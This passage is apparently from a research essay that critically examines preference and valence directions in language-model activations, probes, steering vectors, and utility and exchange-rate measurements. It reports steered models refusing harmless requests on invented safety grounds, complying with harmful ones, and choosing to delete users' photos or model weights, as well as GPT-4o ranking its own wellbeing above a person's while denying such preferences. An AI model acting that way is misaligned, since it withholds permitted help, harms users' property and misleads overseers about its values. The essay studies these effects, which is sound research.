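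This approach partly extends to attention, which also uses a softmax. Within one head and one text, the query corresponds to the context vector and the keys to the token vectors. No fixed inner product on queries survives all the permitted stretches, but one computed from the keys would change with the stretch. It would also differ between texts, because the keys do.

One could measure the length of a small displacement in the residual stream at layer 23 by how much it changes the final prediction. Park, Nief and colleagues mention earlier work that similarly used the geometry of an image-generating network's outputs to define a geometry on its hidden space. In a language model, the resulting angles would vary with the context, and any displacement that does not change the prediction would have zero length.

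Whitening the activations themselves is simpler. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) proposes this as a standard choice of coordinates. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the variances in different directions ranged from 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and were all about 1 afterwards. The procedure works at any layer, and the resulting lengths and angles survive every invertible change of coordinates. But the inner product comes from the activations in a particular data set, not from how the network uses them. Two researchers who whitened the same layer, one with web pages and the other with moral dilemmas, could therefore report different angles between the same two value directions.

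## Whether a value corresponds to one direction

Measuring the angle between two values assumes that each has a direction. Researchers often write as if each had exactly one, in phrases such as "the model's preference vector". Such a phrase can mean that a direction predicts the model's choices, that pushing activations along it changes those choices, or that no other direction does the same. These claims need different evidence and survive different changes of representation. Gilg and colleagues tested all three on Gemma-3-27B. They claim that their vector predicts and causes choices, but not that it is unique.

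### Predicting choices

The ridge probe's scores correlated with the utilities of held-out tasks at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B. To check that the probe was not merely recognising topics, Gilg and colleagues compared it with a text encoder and also changed the preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When they added "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt, the probe's scores for cheese tasks moved with the model's choices (correlation about 0.95). In a harder version, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for example from being fascinated by talks on AI to finding them dull. The probe ranked the task that matched the changed sentence first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

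One test used a prompt that told Gemma it was Damien Kross, an "evil" persona who enjoys other people's suffering. The researchers supplied prewritten answers to 500 harmful requests and 500 matching harmless ones, and read the probe at the end of each answer. The harmful answers scored 4.52 points lower on average without the persona and 1.15 points higher with it. For a probe fitted to the text encoder, which receives the same words but has no preferences to change, the gap went from −3.23 to −1.01. The reversal did not appear in Qwen, or in Gemma when the researchers read the probe at the end of the user's message. In both cases the gap shrank but kept its sign.

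The probe also weakly predicted the evil persona's preferences among ordinary tasks. The persona's utilities have a correlation of −0.146 with the default assistant's, so a probe that only repeated the assistant's preferences would correlate slightly negatively with the persona's. When the assistant's probe was applied to activations recorded under the persona, its predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with the persona's utilities, which accounts for only about 6% of their variance. Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe for each of seven personas, and in all 42 pairings a probe predicted the other persona's utilities better than the similarity between the two sets of utilities would suggest.

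Training a persona into the weights gave mixed results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the original model's probe beat the same baseline for all eleven fine-tuned characters. In a Qwen model fine-tuned to be a sadist, the transfer disappeared in both directions, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05.

All these findings concern a probe's scores, which stay the same under any invertible linear map if the weights are converted along with the activations. The sign of the gap between harmful and harmless answers also stays the same when the origin shifts. But if a second laboratory fits its own probe instead of converting the first one, the ridge penalty can make the scores differ.

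### What the penalty decides

Yao and colleagues point out that a penalty on the squared weights makes the fitted probe depend on the choice of inner product. Suppose two of a network's coordinates both equal u, the degree to which the network likes a task. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all recover u exactly, and a weak ridge penalty selects (0.5, 0.5) because it has the smallest sum of squares. After the second coordinate is tripled, the same penalty selects (0.1, 0.3), which is equivalent to (0.1, 0.9) in the old coordinates.

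The two probes give identical scores for every task in the fitting set, although they are 39 degrees apart. They disagree only when the two copies of u have different values. For example, one probe gives the activation (1, 0) a score of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.1. A persona prompt could produce such activations by changing only one copy. The correlation of 0.867 might therefore stay the same in stretched coordinates while the results for the evil persona changed. Gilg and colleagues did not try other ways of fitting a probe.

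The same ambiguity makes cosines between probes hard to interpret. Probes for the seven personas predict the other personas' utilities with an average correlation of about 0.44, even though their directions look nearly unrelated, with an average cosine of only 0.09 and a maximum of 0.31. Gilg and colleagues warn against taking the low cosines as evidence of different features.

A more robust comparison is the correlation between the scores that two probes, w and w′, give to the same activations:

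r = wᵀΣw′ / √( wᵀΣw · w′ᵀΣw′ )

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If every activation is multiplied by A, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and the probes become A⁻ᵀw and A⁻ᵀw′, so all the factors of A cancel. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, are at right angles. If the first coordinate has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, their scores correlate at (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. This number does depend on which tasks supply the activations, so it is a fact about the probes and a set of tasks together.

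### Changing choices

Steering one task up and the other down at the same time moved Gemma's choice probability from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Steering only one task produced about half that change. When both tasks were harmless, steering one down could determine the choice, but steering one up had little effect, perhaps because the model already rated most harmless tasks highly.

Gilg and colleagues chose the strongest push they display, 6% of the average activation length, after seeing the results. That choice does not explain the effect, since a push of 5% already produced a swing of 0.94. The vector also worked under six persona prompts, moving the average probability from about 0.05 to 0.95. It could even make the evil persona pick harmless tasks, which should not happen if the vector merely made the model follow its persona more closely.

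"Preference vector" is a rather narrow name, because the vector affects much more than the choice between tasks. A push of +5% raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, while a push of −5% made the model refuse harmless requests on invented safety grounds. In open conversation, a blind judge rated the evil persona as more evil after a positive push, but still rated the default assistant at the bottom of the scale.

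The name also refers to more than one vector, because the researchers fitted a separate probe at each layer. Reading works best around layer 32, but steering works best at layer 23 and hardly at all above layer 35. The probes from layer 29 onwards have cosines of at least 0.5 with one another but are nearly orthogonal to those from the early layers. These comparisons pass the strict test because a rotation that preserves the model's outputs rotates the residual stream the same way at every layer.

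Gilg and colleagues also read the probe and steered with the vector at different tokens. They read the probe at the token that closes the user's message but steered on the tokens of the task descriptions. In another experiment, they replaced the activation at the closing token with one from a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the model's choice more than half the time at layers 28 to 34, but almost never at layers up to 24. Steering thus seems to act on how the model evaluates each task, before the outcome of the comparison reaches the closing token.

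Uniform rescaling does not affect the steering recipe, because it states the push as a share of the average activation length. A stretch does affect it, because the recipe uses a probe's weights as the push. (Dual steering avoids this step, but only at the last layer.)

| Finding | Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|
| The probe predicts held-out utilities at 0.867 | survives | survives if one converts the probe; a refitted one may differ |
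| The gap between harmful and harmless answers changes sign under the evil persona | survives | the same |
| Adding this particular vector moves the choice from 0.01 to 0.99 | survives | survives if one converts the vector |
| Adding a probe's own weights, at 6% of the average activation length, controls choices | survives | fails |
| Random vectors of equal length have no effect | survives | fails, because the lengths are no longer equal |
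| The persona probes have an average cosine of 0.09 | survives | fails |

### Whether other directions do the same

To look for other directions that predict preferences, Gilg and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated the procedure. The new probes predicted utilities for the usual mix of tasks almost as well as the original, which is unsurprising with 5,376 coordinates and 4,000 tasks. But on topics left out of the fitting, performance collapsed after the first removal. The original direction therefore holds most of the signal that generalises across topics.

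The original probe's direction captures only part of the signal that generalises across personas. Over about twenty persona prompts, the second probe tracked the utilities nearly as well as the original, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the shifts in preference caused by personas occupy at least two dimensions.

They also removed the direction while the model was running, to test whether the model's choices depended on it. Gemma's most frequent choice stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they removed the direction at layer 23, where steering works best. Steering with this direction can therefore change a choice, but the model doesn't need the direction to choose. The simplest explanation is that the model also uses other directions.

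Oddly, removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving only 75% to 96% the same. Random directions had no effect in the steering experiment, but that experiment measured the average shift towards the favoured task, so changes towards and away from that task could have cancelled out.

The removal also has a coordinate problem, because an activation can move in different directions to bring a probe's score to zero. With the probe (1, 0), the activation (3, 5) can move along (1, 0) to (0, 5) or along (1, 1) to (0, 2), and both have a score of zero. Gilg and colleagues moved the activation along the probe's weights, which is the shortest route under the ordinary inner product. Moving it in another direction might disturb the choices more.

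### The proof that behaviour leaves the vector open

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. Suppose we add αv to an activation, where α is the strength. For small pushes, the scores of all possible next tokens change by approximately αJv. Here J is the Jacobian, which has a row for each token and a column for each coordinate of the activation. If the later layers ignore some direction n, then Jn = 0, and

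J(v + βn) = Jv + βJn = Jv

for every number β. Infinitely many vectors therefore have the same effect as v. More prompts do not help if the later layers ignore n for all of them.

The algebra is correct, but it matters only if some direction has exactly zero effect. LayerNorm models have one, the all-ones direction, because every block removes it from its input. Llama and Qwen, the models that Venkatesh and Kurapath tested, use RMSNorm, which does not remove it. Their Jacobians also have far more rows than columns, so their shape doesn't force any direction to have exactly zero effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath observe that many directions have small effects, which supports approximate equivalence at most.

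Directions that later layers ignore can make cosines between steering vectors misleading, as the all-ones direction does in LayerNorm models. The natural remedy is to make claims about the whole class of vectors with the same effect, which includes a steering vector v plus any multiple of an ignored direction n. This class survives every invertible linear map A, because v + βn becomes Av + βAn and the later layers ignore An in the new coordinates. A model could still have a single value direction if all vectors in a class count as one. The removal experiment in Gemma is stronger evidence against a single direction, since it suggests that several directions with different effects contribute to the same choices.

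### Testing the experiments

Venkatesh and Kurapath computed steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, using differences between average activations at a middle layer. They then added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector and used classifiers to score the resulting texts for the trait. They compared the scores with and without the random vector using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible.

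With ten random vectors per trait, the effect size d averaged 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. If the texts were independent, chance would give about 0.11 with 100 prompts per condition, so adding these vectors had little or no detectable effect on the traits. A larger test with 50 random vectors per trait gave averages from 0.08 to 0.29, with three of the ten averages above 0.2.

They also compared each steering vector with the first principal component of the same activations, which is the direction of greatest variance. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d never exceeded about 0.25. They take this as evidence that vectors pointing in very different directions can steer equally well.

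Two vectors will also seem to steer equally well if neither steers much. To rule this out, we need to know how far the original vector moved each trait from its unsteered level. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the unsteered scores but give no effect sizes for this comparison. The principal components give another reason to doubt that the vectors steer much. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the method could have returned its opposite instead. If the component really changed a trait, its opposite should change it the other way. Large effects would therefore match in all ten cases only if the sign was right every time, whereas small effects would match with either sign.

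The network does not ignore the random vectors either. In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how far each intervention moved the next-token scores, which would not change if the network ignored the added vector. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved the scores 85% to 105% as far as the original steering did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama.

They stress instead that adding the perpendicular vector changed the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as switching to a random steering vector did. Geometry would lead to similar ratios even if the network were equally sensitive to all directions. Switching removes the old vector and adds a new one, usually at nearly right angles to it, so it moves the activation about √2 times as far as adding a vector does. The expected ratio is therefore about 1/√2, or 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.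 Llama's are lower because its original steering vectors had larger effects, which the switch removes.

Their estimate of how many directions the network ignores has a different flaw. They computed it from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts and found that only 57 to 139 directions had noticeable variance, out of 4,096 in Llama and 2,048 in Qwen. But 200 prompts can never show variance in more than 200 directions. More importantly, this measures where activations vary, not what later layers do with them. It bears on how well the data determine a probe, whose weights are free wherever the activations do not vary, but it leaves the ambiguity of steering vectors unmeasured. The cut-off for "noticeable" was also an absolute number, so doubling all activations could change the count. (The paper's stated shares of ignored directions, 94% and 86%, do not follow from its own formula, which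 gives 98.6% and 93.2%.)

Venkatesh and Kurapath did not test the linear approximation at the strengths they used. They varied α from 0 to 3 and found that the trait scores stayed close with and without the addition. A test of linearity would check whether doubling α doubles the change in the next-token scores. In another experiment, with different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisier classifiers, but noise would normally make d smaller, because it increases the standard deviation that d divides by.

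A trait score reduces a text to one number, which can't determine a vector with thousands of coordinates. Many vectors will raise formality equally while changing the text differently in other respects. The same holds for the probability of choosing a task, so Gilg and colleagues' steering result shows that their vector works but cannot show that it is the only one that does. The set of equivalent vectors shrinks as one compares more of the model's behaviour.

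### Pain and pleasure

Researchers have also both read and steered a direction in several studies of valence, the good or bad quality of a state. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, asked Gemma-2-9B to choose 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. Some prompts attached pain to choosing 3, and others attached pleasure to choosing 2. A probe separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly from the first layers on. This is weak evidence of a value, because the prompts contain the word "pain" or "pleasure" and the researchers tested the probe on the same prompts they had fitted it to.

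Steering along the difference between the average pleasure and pain activations had much less effect. At layer 15, the strongest pushes raised the probability of choosing 2 over 3 from about 78% to 90% in one direction and lowered it to 42% in the other. At layer 13, the effect was the opposite of the one expected. A vector of the same length taken from the output weights for "2" and "3" shifted the log-odds about fifty times as far in the positive direction. As with Qwen in the preference study, being able to read a value accurately from a direction did not guarantee that steering along it would work.

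*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reports stronger effects for a pain direction. The researchers found it by comparing sentences about painful situations with controls on topics such as fear and anger in 25 open models, and it separated the two groups in every model. When they added it to three fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models, the models chose buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without it.

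How close this direction is to fear depends on the baseline subtracted. The researchers usually subtract the average of the controls from pain, which gives a cosine of 0.12 between pain and fear. When both directions start from neutral sentences, the cosine is 0.58. For example, if neutral is at (0, 0), fear at (2, 0) and pain at (2, 2), pain and fear have a cosine of 0.71 measured from neutral, but the step from fear to pain is at right angles to the fear direction. Rotating the representation changes none of these cosines, but the angle between pain and fear has a definite value only when the baseline is specified.

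Tagliabue and colleagues also had to steer at an earlier layer than the one where they extracted the vector, because at the extraction layer it was only about a tenth as long as the activations. At the layer they chose, the ratio was 0.6, ten times the strongest push shown for the preference vector. Even if the vector separates pain from fear at a late layer, it may not represent pain at the earlier layer where they used it to steer.

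Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, retested the direction with a better control. He used random vectors scaled to change the model's next-token predictions as much as the pain vector did, rather than random vectors of equal length. This matching depends only on outputs, so it survives every change of representation. A probe could tell injected pain from injected sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy at the point where the model began to describe its state. Yet at roughly the original strength, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. Anyone who claims that a direction causes behaviour therefore has to specify which behaviour. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials, but under the same vector it chose to delete photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp at least 80% of the time.

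Another experiment tests whether models use a direction, not only whether it exists. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, added a positive or negative valence vector while a model processed text about one of two meaningless "zones". They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone to continue in. Even when the words were identical in every condition, the steering changed the choice in five of seven models, and it had a larger effect than steering with directions for concepts such as size or speed.

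The researchers repeated the test on versions of OLMo-2-32B saved during training. The valence vectors from these versions had cosines close to 1, so the direction hardly changed. But its influence on choice was small at first and grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. So a probe could have found the direction before the model's choices depended much on it.

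Gemma-3-27B was one of the two models without a robust effect, although Gilg and colleagues could steer its choices almost completely. The experiments differ in several ways, including the steering layer (31 for valence and 23 for preferences). Still, a vector for pleasant and unpleasant states may not be interchangeable with one fitted to preferences, even in the same model.

### What would settle the question

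To test whether a value corresponds to one direction, researchers would have to remove more than one. They could remove the directions found by repeated probing, in increasing numbers, until the model's choices broke down. As a control, they could remove random sets of directions that disturb the outputs equally, as in Ferrara's experiment. If removing a few probed directions were enough, the value would correspond to a small subspace, and any invertible linear map would preserve its dimension. If the choices broke down only when the random removals broke them too, the preference would probably be spread too widely for a "preference vector" to capture. In either case, researchers should test more than one way of bringing the score to zero.

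The comparison of steering vectors lacks a baseline with no steering. If a vector raised a formality score by 0.30 and the same vector plus an addition raised it by 0.29, the two would be nearly equivalent for that trait. If they raised it by 0.02 and 0.01, the small difference would mean little because neither had much effect. To find additions that don't affect the network's outputs, researchers could compute the Jacobian for many prompts, look for directions with almost no effect on any of them, and check that the outputs stay the same at full steering strength.

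Researchers need to test the persona results with a probe fitted under a different inner product, for example after whitening the activations. If this probe's scores also changed sign under the evil persona, the ridge penalty would not be responsible for the reversal. To find out how the two vectors in Gemma are related, researchers could also fit a valence probe and a preference probe at the same layer, apply both to the same tasks, and correlate their scores. A correlation near 1 would mean that the probes measure the same thing on those tasks, even if their weights pointed in very different directions.

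## Whether it makes sense to say how much more a model values one thing than another

Even if a preference has a single direction in a network, a probe's scores along it are only as meaningful as the utilities researchers used to fit the probe. Suppose a probe gives one task a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The model might value the first task twice as much as the second, value it more by a definite amount, or only rank it higher. Which reading the scores support depends on how much the utilities can change while still predicting the same choices.

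### What the choices determine

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to 500 outcomes for 23 language models, 18 of them open and five proprietary. In most experiments they put each question to the model ten times. In Thurstone's formula, which they fitted to the answers, the probability of choosing x over y depends on the means μ and spreads σ of the two options only through the ratio

(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)).

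Adding the same constant to every mean doesn't change any probability, because the formula uses only the difference between two means, not the means themselves. Multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number a doesn't change any probability either, because the difference and the square root are both multiplied by a, which cancels.

For example, suppose a model's utilities are 1 for a kayak, 2 for a parrot and 4 for a horse, each with a spread of 1. The model picks the parrot over the kayak 76% of the time. If we multiply everything by 10 and add 100 to the means, the utilities become 110, 120 and 140, with spreads of 10, and the 76% doesn't change. The parrot had twice the utility of the kayak before the change and has 1.09 times as much afterwards. The step from parrot to horse is twice the step from kayak to parrot in both versions.

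With many options, changes to the zero and the unit are in general the only ones that leave the formula's probabilities the same. Three options are too few, because they give only three probabilities, and four numbers remain unknown after the zero and the unit are fixed by convention. With 500 options, there are 998 numbers to find but more than a hundred times as many pairs to compare. The fitted means therefore form an interval scale, like Celsius temperatures. Their order and the ratios of their differences are meaningful, but calling one option "twice as valuable" as another is not.

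Researchers describe the scale of utilities in different ways. Mazeika and colleagues write that preferences define a utility function "unique up to monotonic transformations", which makes the scale ordinal. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which trained language models to score how pleasant a scenario is, calls utilities "defined up to a positive affine transformation", which makes the scale interval. The two statements are compatible because they concern different evidence. Knowing which option wins each comparison fixes only the order of the options. Choice frequencies or choices between gambles can also fix the spacing, but only under further assumptions.

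### How the spacing depends on the assumed noise

Thurstone's formula assumes that the worth of each option varies independently and follows a Gaussian distribution. A common alternative replaces the cumulative normal distribution Φ with the logistic function s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose option A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 99% of its comparisons with C. If all spreads are equal, the gap in worth between A and C is 9.2 times the gap between A and B under the Gaussian formula, and 11.3 times under the logistic formula. Both formulas rank A first, B second and C third.

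The Gaussian and logistic formulas make slightly different predictions, so it is possible in principle to test which one fits the data better. If A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C equally often, A should beat C in 97.7% of trials under the Gaussian formula and 96.5% under the logistic one. Ten or twenty answers per pair are too few to detect this difference, but combining the answers from thousands of pairs might be enough.

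The accuracy that researchers usually report cannot distinguish between sets of utilities that rank the options the same way but space them differently. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the model's choices to a winner for each pair and counted how often the fitted utilities picked the same winner. The formula always predicts that the option with the higher mean wins, so squaring a set of positive means would change the ratios of differences between them but leave the accuracy the same. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports accuracy above 85% for all its fits, which is good evidence for the order of the utilities but no evidence for their spacing.

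Choice frequencies also may not measure strength of preference. A model might choose $11 over $10 every time, because nothing counts in favour of $10, yet choose a pet parrot over either sum about half the time. Thurstone's formula would then have to treat the extra dollar as a large gain or the parrot's value as wildly variable, because it assumes that the values of the options fluctuate independently. The values of two sums of money rise and fall almost entirely together, so even a tiny difference between them reliably decides the choice.

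The measured strength of a preference also depends on the temperature, a number that controls how random a model's choices are when it generates text. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of answering "A" over "B" to any given question, so preferences look twice as strong although the model's weights are the same. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between the mean utilities at different temperatures. This supports the claim that temperature has little effect on ratios of differences, but it cannot show that the strengths stayed the same, because doubling all the differences leaves a correlation unchanged.

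An option's position in the prompt can distort even the ratios. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever option was listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They interpret this as how the models express indifference in a forced choice, and average over both orders to get 50%. Averaging improved predictions for held-out pairs, but with a position bias it can also shrink weak preferences. Suppose the log-odds in favour of an option are 1, and being listed first adds 4 while being listed second subtracts 4. The option wins 99% of the time when listed first and 5% when listed second, which averages to 52%, compared with 73% without the bias. An option with log-odds of 5 would average 87%. In Thurstone's units with equal spreads, the second preference then looks more than twenty times as strong as the first, instead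 of about four times.

### Checking the spacing with gambles

Gambles can be used to measure spacing in a way that does not depend on the shape of the noise. In expected utility theory, the utility of a gamble is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 2, an even chance of either should have a utility of 1. Squaring all three utilities would break this rule, because the gamble's utility would still be 1 but the average would rise to 2. Only changes to the unit or the zero point preserve the rule for every gamble.

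Mazeika and colleagues tested this by including gambles among the options and fitting utilities to them as they did to the other options. They then compared each gamble's utility with the weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The mean error was smaller in more capable models. The same was true when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, and there the error had a correlation of about −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For example, the researchers compared the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with the utilities of victories by particular candidates.

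This is the best evidence in the study that the spacing between utilities means something, since two ways of measuring it increasingly agree, though the agreement is still a matter of degree. The error is in units of utility, so its size matters only relative to their range. An error of 0.2 is small if utilities run from −3 to 3, as they roughly do in the study, but large if they run from 0 to 0.5.

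Some of the study's other findings also depend on this spacing between utilities. To test whether models accept changes to their values, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped. They defined the severity of a flip as the difference between the model's current utilities for the two outcomes, and correlated it with the utility the model gave to that future. Larger models tended to give lower utility to futures with more severe flips. Changing the unit or zero point of the utility scale doesn't affect this correlation, but stretching one part of the scale more than another could.

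These limits also apply to probes. Doubling every utility and adding 3 doubles the ridge regression weights and adjusts the constant, but the probe's direction and its correlation with held-out utilities stay the same. The correlation of 0.87 that Gilg and colleagues reported would therefore not change. However, a probe score of zero does not mean that the model regards a task as neither good nor bad. A different assumption about the noise could also change the probe's direction, because it would change the utility scale nonlinearly.

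### Exchange rates

The most widely discussed numbers in the study of Mazeika and colleagues are exchange rates, such as the number of lives in one country that a model treats as equivalent to one life in another. They offered the model different quantities N of various goods, including lives saved and years of healthy life, and fitted a curve to the utilities of each good X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

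The slope a_X measures how much the model cares about quantity, and b_X is the utility of a single unit. To find how many units m of good Y are worth as much as n units of good X, we set the two utilities equal:

a_X ln n + b_X = a_Y ln m + b_Y

Solving for m gives

m = n^(a_X/a_Y) · exp( (b_X − b_Y)/a_Y ).

Replacing every utility U with cU + d, where c is positive, changes each slope a to ca and each constant b to cb + d. In the formula for m, c cancels from both ratios and d cancels from the difference b_X − b_Y, so the exchange rate stays the same. The claim that n units of X and m units of Y have equal utility also survives every other change that preserves order, since equal numbers remain equal. An exchange rate can therefore be meaningful even if the spacing of the utilities is not.

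In the 2025 results, GPT-4o treated roughly ten lives in the United States as worth one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives as worth one atheist life. It valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly. These findings cover one model and one way of asking, and later work has found that such exchange rates shift with context.

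The ten in the first result is a ratio between numbers of people, which have a natural zero, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o values a Japanese life ten times as much as an American one. If the two curves have the same slope a, the utility of one Japanese life exceeds that of one American life by a · ln 10, which is also the difference in utility between saving ten Americans and saving one. The ratio of the two utilities could be any number, depending on where we set zero on the utility scale.

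### Why a single rate can mislead

The rate is the same at every quantity only if the two slopes are equal. Suppose one good has a = 2 and b = 1, and the other has a = 1 and b = 0. One unit of the first is worth e, or about 2.7, units of the second. Ten units are worth e · 10², or about 272. The rate per unit rises from 2.7 to 27, although the utility functions have not changed. Even if the slopes differ by only 10%, the rate doubles between one unit and a thousand.

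The rate also depends on which good we start from. In the same example, one unit of the second good is worth 0.61 units of the first, which implies a rate of 1.6 instead of 2.7. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into one rate that is the same either way. This makes their chart clear, but if the slopes differ, the combined rate falls between rates taken at different points on the curves.

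Rates also cannot be combined by multiplication when the slopes are unequal. Suppose a third good has a = 2 and b = 0. One unit of the first good is still worth 2.7 of the second, and one unit of the second is worth one of the third. Multiplying these rates gives 2.7 units of the third good for one of the first, but the rate calculated directly from the curves is 1.6. This affects charts that express every good relative to one reference, such as lives in Japan, because a different reference could change the rates between the other goods.

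When the utility curves are flat, a small difference in utility can produce a large exchange rate. If b_X exceeds b_Y by 0.46 and both slopes are 1, one unit of X is worth 1.6 units of Y. If both slopes are 0.2, it is worth ten. So a rate of ten to one may indicate a strong preference for one group, or a weak preference and little interest in how many people are involved. A reader needs the slopes as well as the rate to tell these apart.

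Flat curves magnify errors of fit in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues excluded goods whose curves had a mean squared error above 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.22 in utility. An error of that size changes an exchange rate by a factor of 1.25 when the slope is 1, and by a factor of 3 when the slope is 0.2. The cut-off also depends on the unit of utility, because doubling all utilities would quadruple the squared errors and exclude more goods. Stating the error as a share of the variance in utility would avoid this.

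Another experiment in the study measures an equivalence more directly. To find out how models discount the future, Mazeika and colleagues offered them a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, they looked for the sum at which the model chose the two options equally often. If $2,000 in a year is as good as $1,000 now, the discount factor over a year is 0.5. GPT-4o's discount factors closely followed a hyperbola, as those of humans tend to, so the discount per month shrinks as the delay grows.

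The point at which a model chooses two options equally often doesn't depend much on the assumed noise, since any symmetrical noise gives 50% at equal utilities. Finding it also requires no curve for the value of money. One could also measure exchange rates between lives by changing one quantity until the choices split evenly, and repeating this at several quantities. This would give a table of equivalences instead of a single rate, but it would rely on fewer assumptions. The discount factor, however, applies to sums of money. To say how much a model discounts utility itself, one would need ratios of utilities, which require a defined zero point.

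### What a zero point would add

The fitted curves can't determine that zero, because ln N falls without limit as N approaches zero, which would make saving nobody infinitely bad. Forced choices between two outcomes can't determine it either. A model can answer "A" because it prefers a toothache to a broken leg or because it prefers a holiday to a free lunch, so the answer doesn't show whether either option is good.

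If we could find the zero point of the model's utilities, we could say that an outcome is good or bad for the model, not only better or worse than another. The utilities would then form a ratio scale, on which "twice as good" is meaningful.

We can find a zero point from a model's choices if one of the options is to go without. For instance, we might ask whether the model prefers a kayak and a parrot to a kayak alone. If it is indifferent, the parrot is worth nothing to it, provided that owning a kayak doesn't affect the worth of a parrot. We could also let the model end an experience, such as a conversation, and look for the point at which it is indifferent between continuing and stopping. Both methods treat some state as neutral, such as having no parrot or the conversation being over, but the model might rate that state as good or bad.

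### The zero point in the AI wellbeing study

*AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Mazeika and others at the Center for AI Safety, reports a zero point of this kind. The researchers study what they call functional wellbeing, behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with clear moral status. They don't claim that the models are conscious.

The Center for AI Safety describes three kinds of measure. Models rate their own happiness, calmness and other emotions from 1 to 7. They also choose between past and future experiences, which gives each experience a positive or negative utility. The third kind is effects on behaviour, such as whether the model ends a conversation early. The researchers place the zero on the utility scale and link it to behaviour by giving the model a tool for ending the conversation. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the study,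 models used this tool significantly more in very negative conversations, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

How often a model ends conversations is better evidence for the direction of its utility scale than for the position of the zero. Suppose a model ends 40% of conversations with a utility of −2, 10% of those at −1, 3% at 0 and 1% at +1. It stops more often as utility falls, but the rate doesn't change abruptly at 0, and adding 1 to every utility would describe the same behaviour equally well. The behaviour would locate the zero if the stopping rate changed abruptly there, or if the model were indifferent there between continuing and stopping. Even then, training a model to keep helping users could make it continue conversations that it would otherwise rate as bad.

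The position of the zero matters because several scores lie close to it. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Center for AI Safety reports +2.30 for conversations in which users share good personal news or reflections, +0.70 for coding and debugging, +0.13 for legal and compliance tasks, −0.04 for nonsensical input, −0.33 for tedious tasks and −1.63 for attempts to make the model break its rules. If the true zero were 0.4 lower, nonsensical input and tedious tasks would both count as good experiences, and conversations about personal news or reflections would be 2.5 times as good as coding instead of 3.3 times. The order of the scores and the differences between them would stay the same.

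### How far the measures agree

The Center for AI Safety reports that its measures of wellbeing agree more closely in larger models. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one sign that such states become more coherent with scale. Agreement matters because a score that correlated with nothing else would hardly count as a measure of wellbeing. But a correlation doesn't show whether two measures place the zero point, where good experiences turn into bad ones, in the same place. For example, if four experiences have utilities of −2, −0.5, 1 and 2, and the model rates its own happiness during them as 3, 4.5, 6 and 7, the two measures correlate perfectly. Yet the second experience has a negative utility, while the model rates it slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4. A better test would count how often the measures agree on whether an experience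 is good or bad.

The study's most striking evidence for a common quantity comes from inputs optimised to be as attractive as possible to a model, including images that look like coloured static to a person. The researchers used only the model's choices to guide the optimisation, but according to the walk-through, its average self-rating also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and its open-ended answers became more positive. In another test, models could pick repeatedly among four unlabelled options, one of which led to such images. Over 100 rounds, three models picked that option 61% to 82% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. An image made for one model had little or no effect on others. All these results concern changes and comparisons, so they would hold wherever the zero point was set.

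An earlier study, *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), found less agreement when it compared what models said they preferred with what they did. The two matched better in some models and conditions than in others, and the answers were not consistent when the researchers varied the set-up. The researchers remained uncertain whether their methods measured welfare at all.

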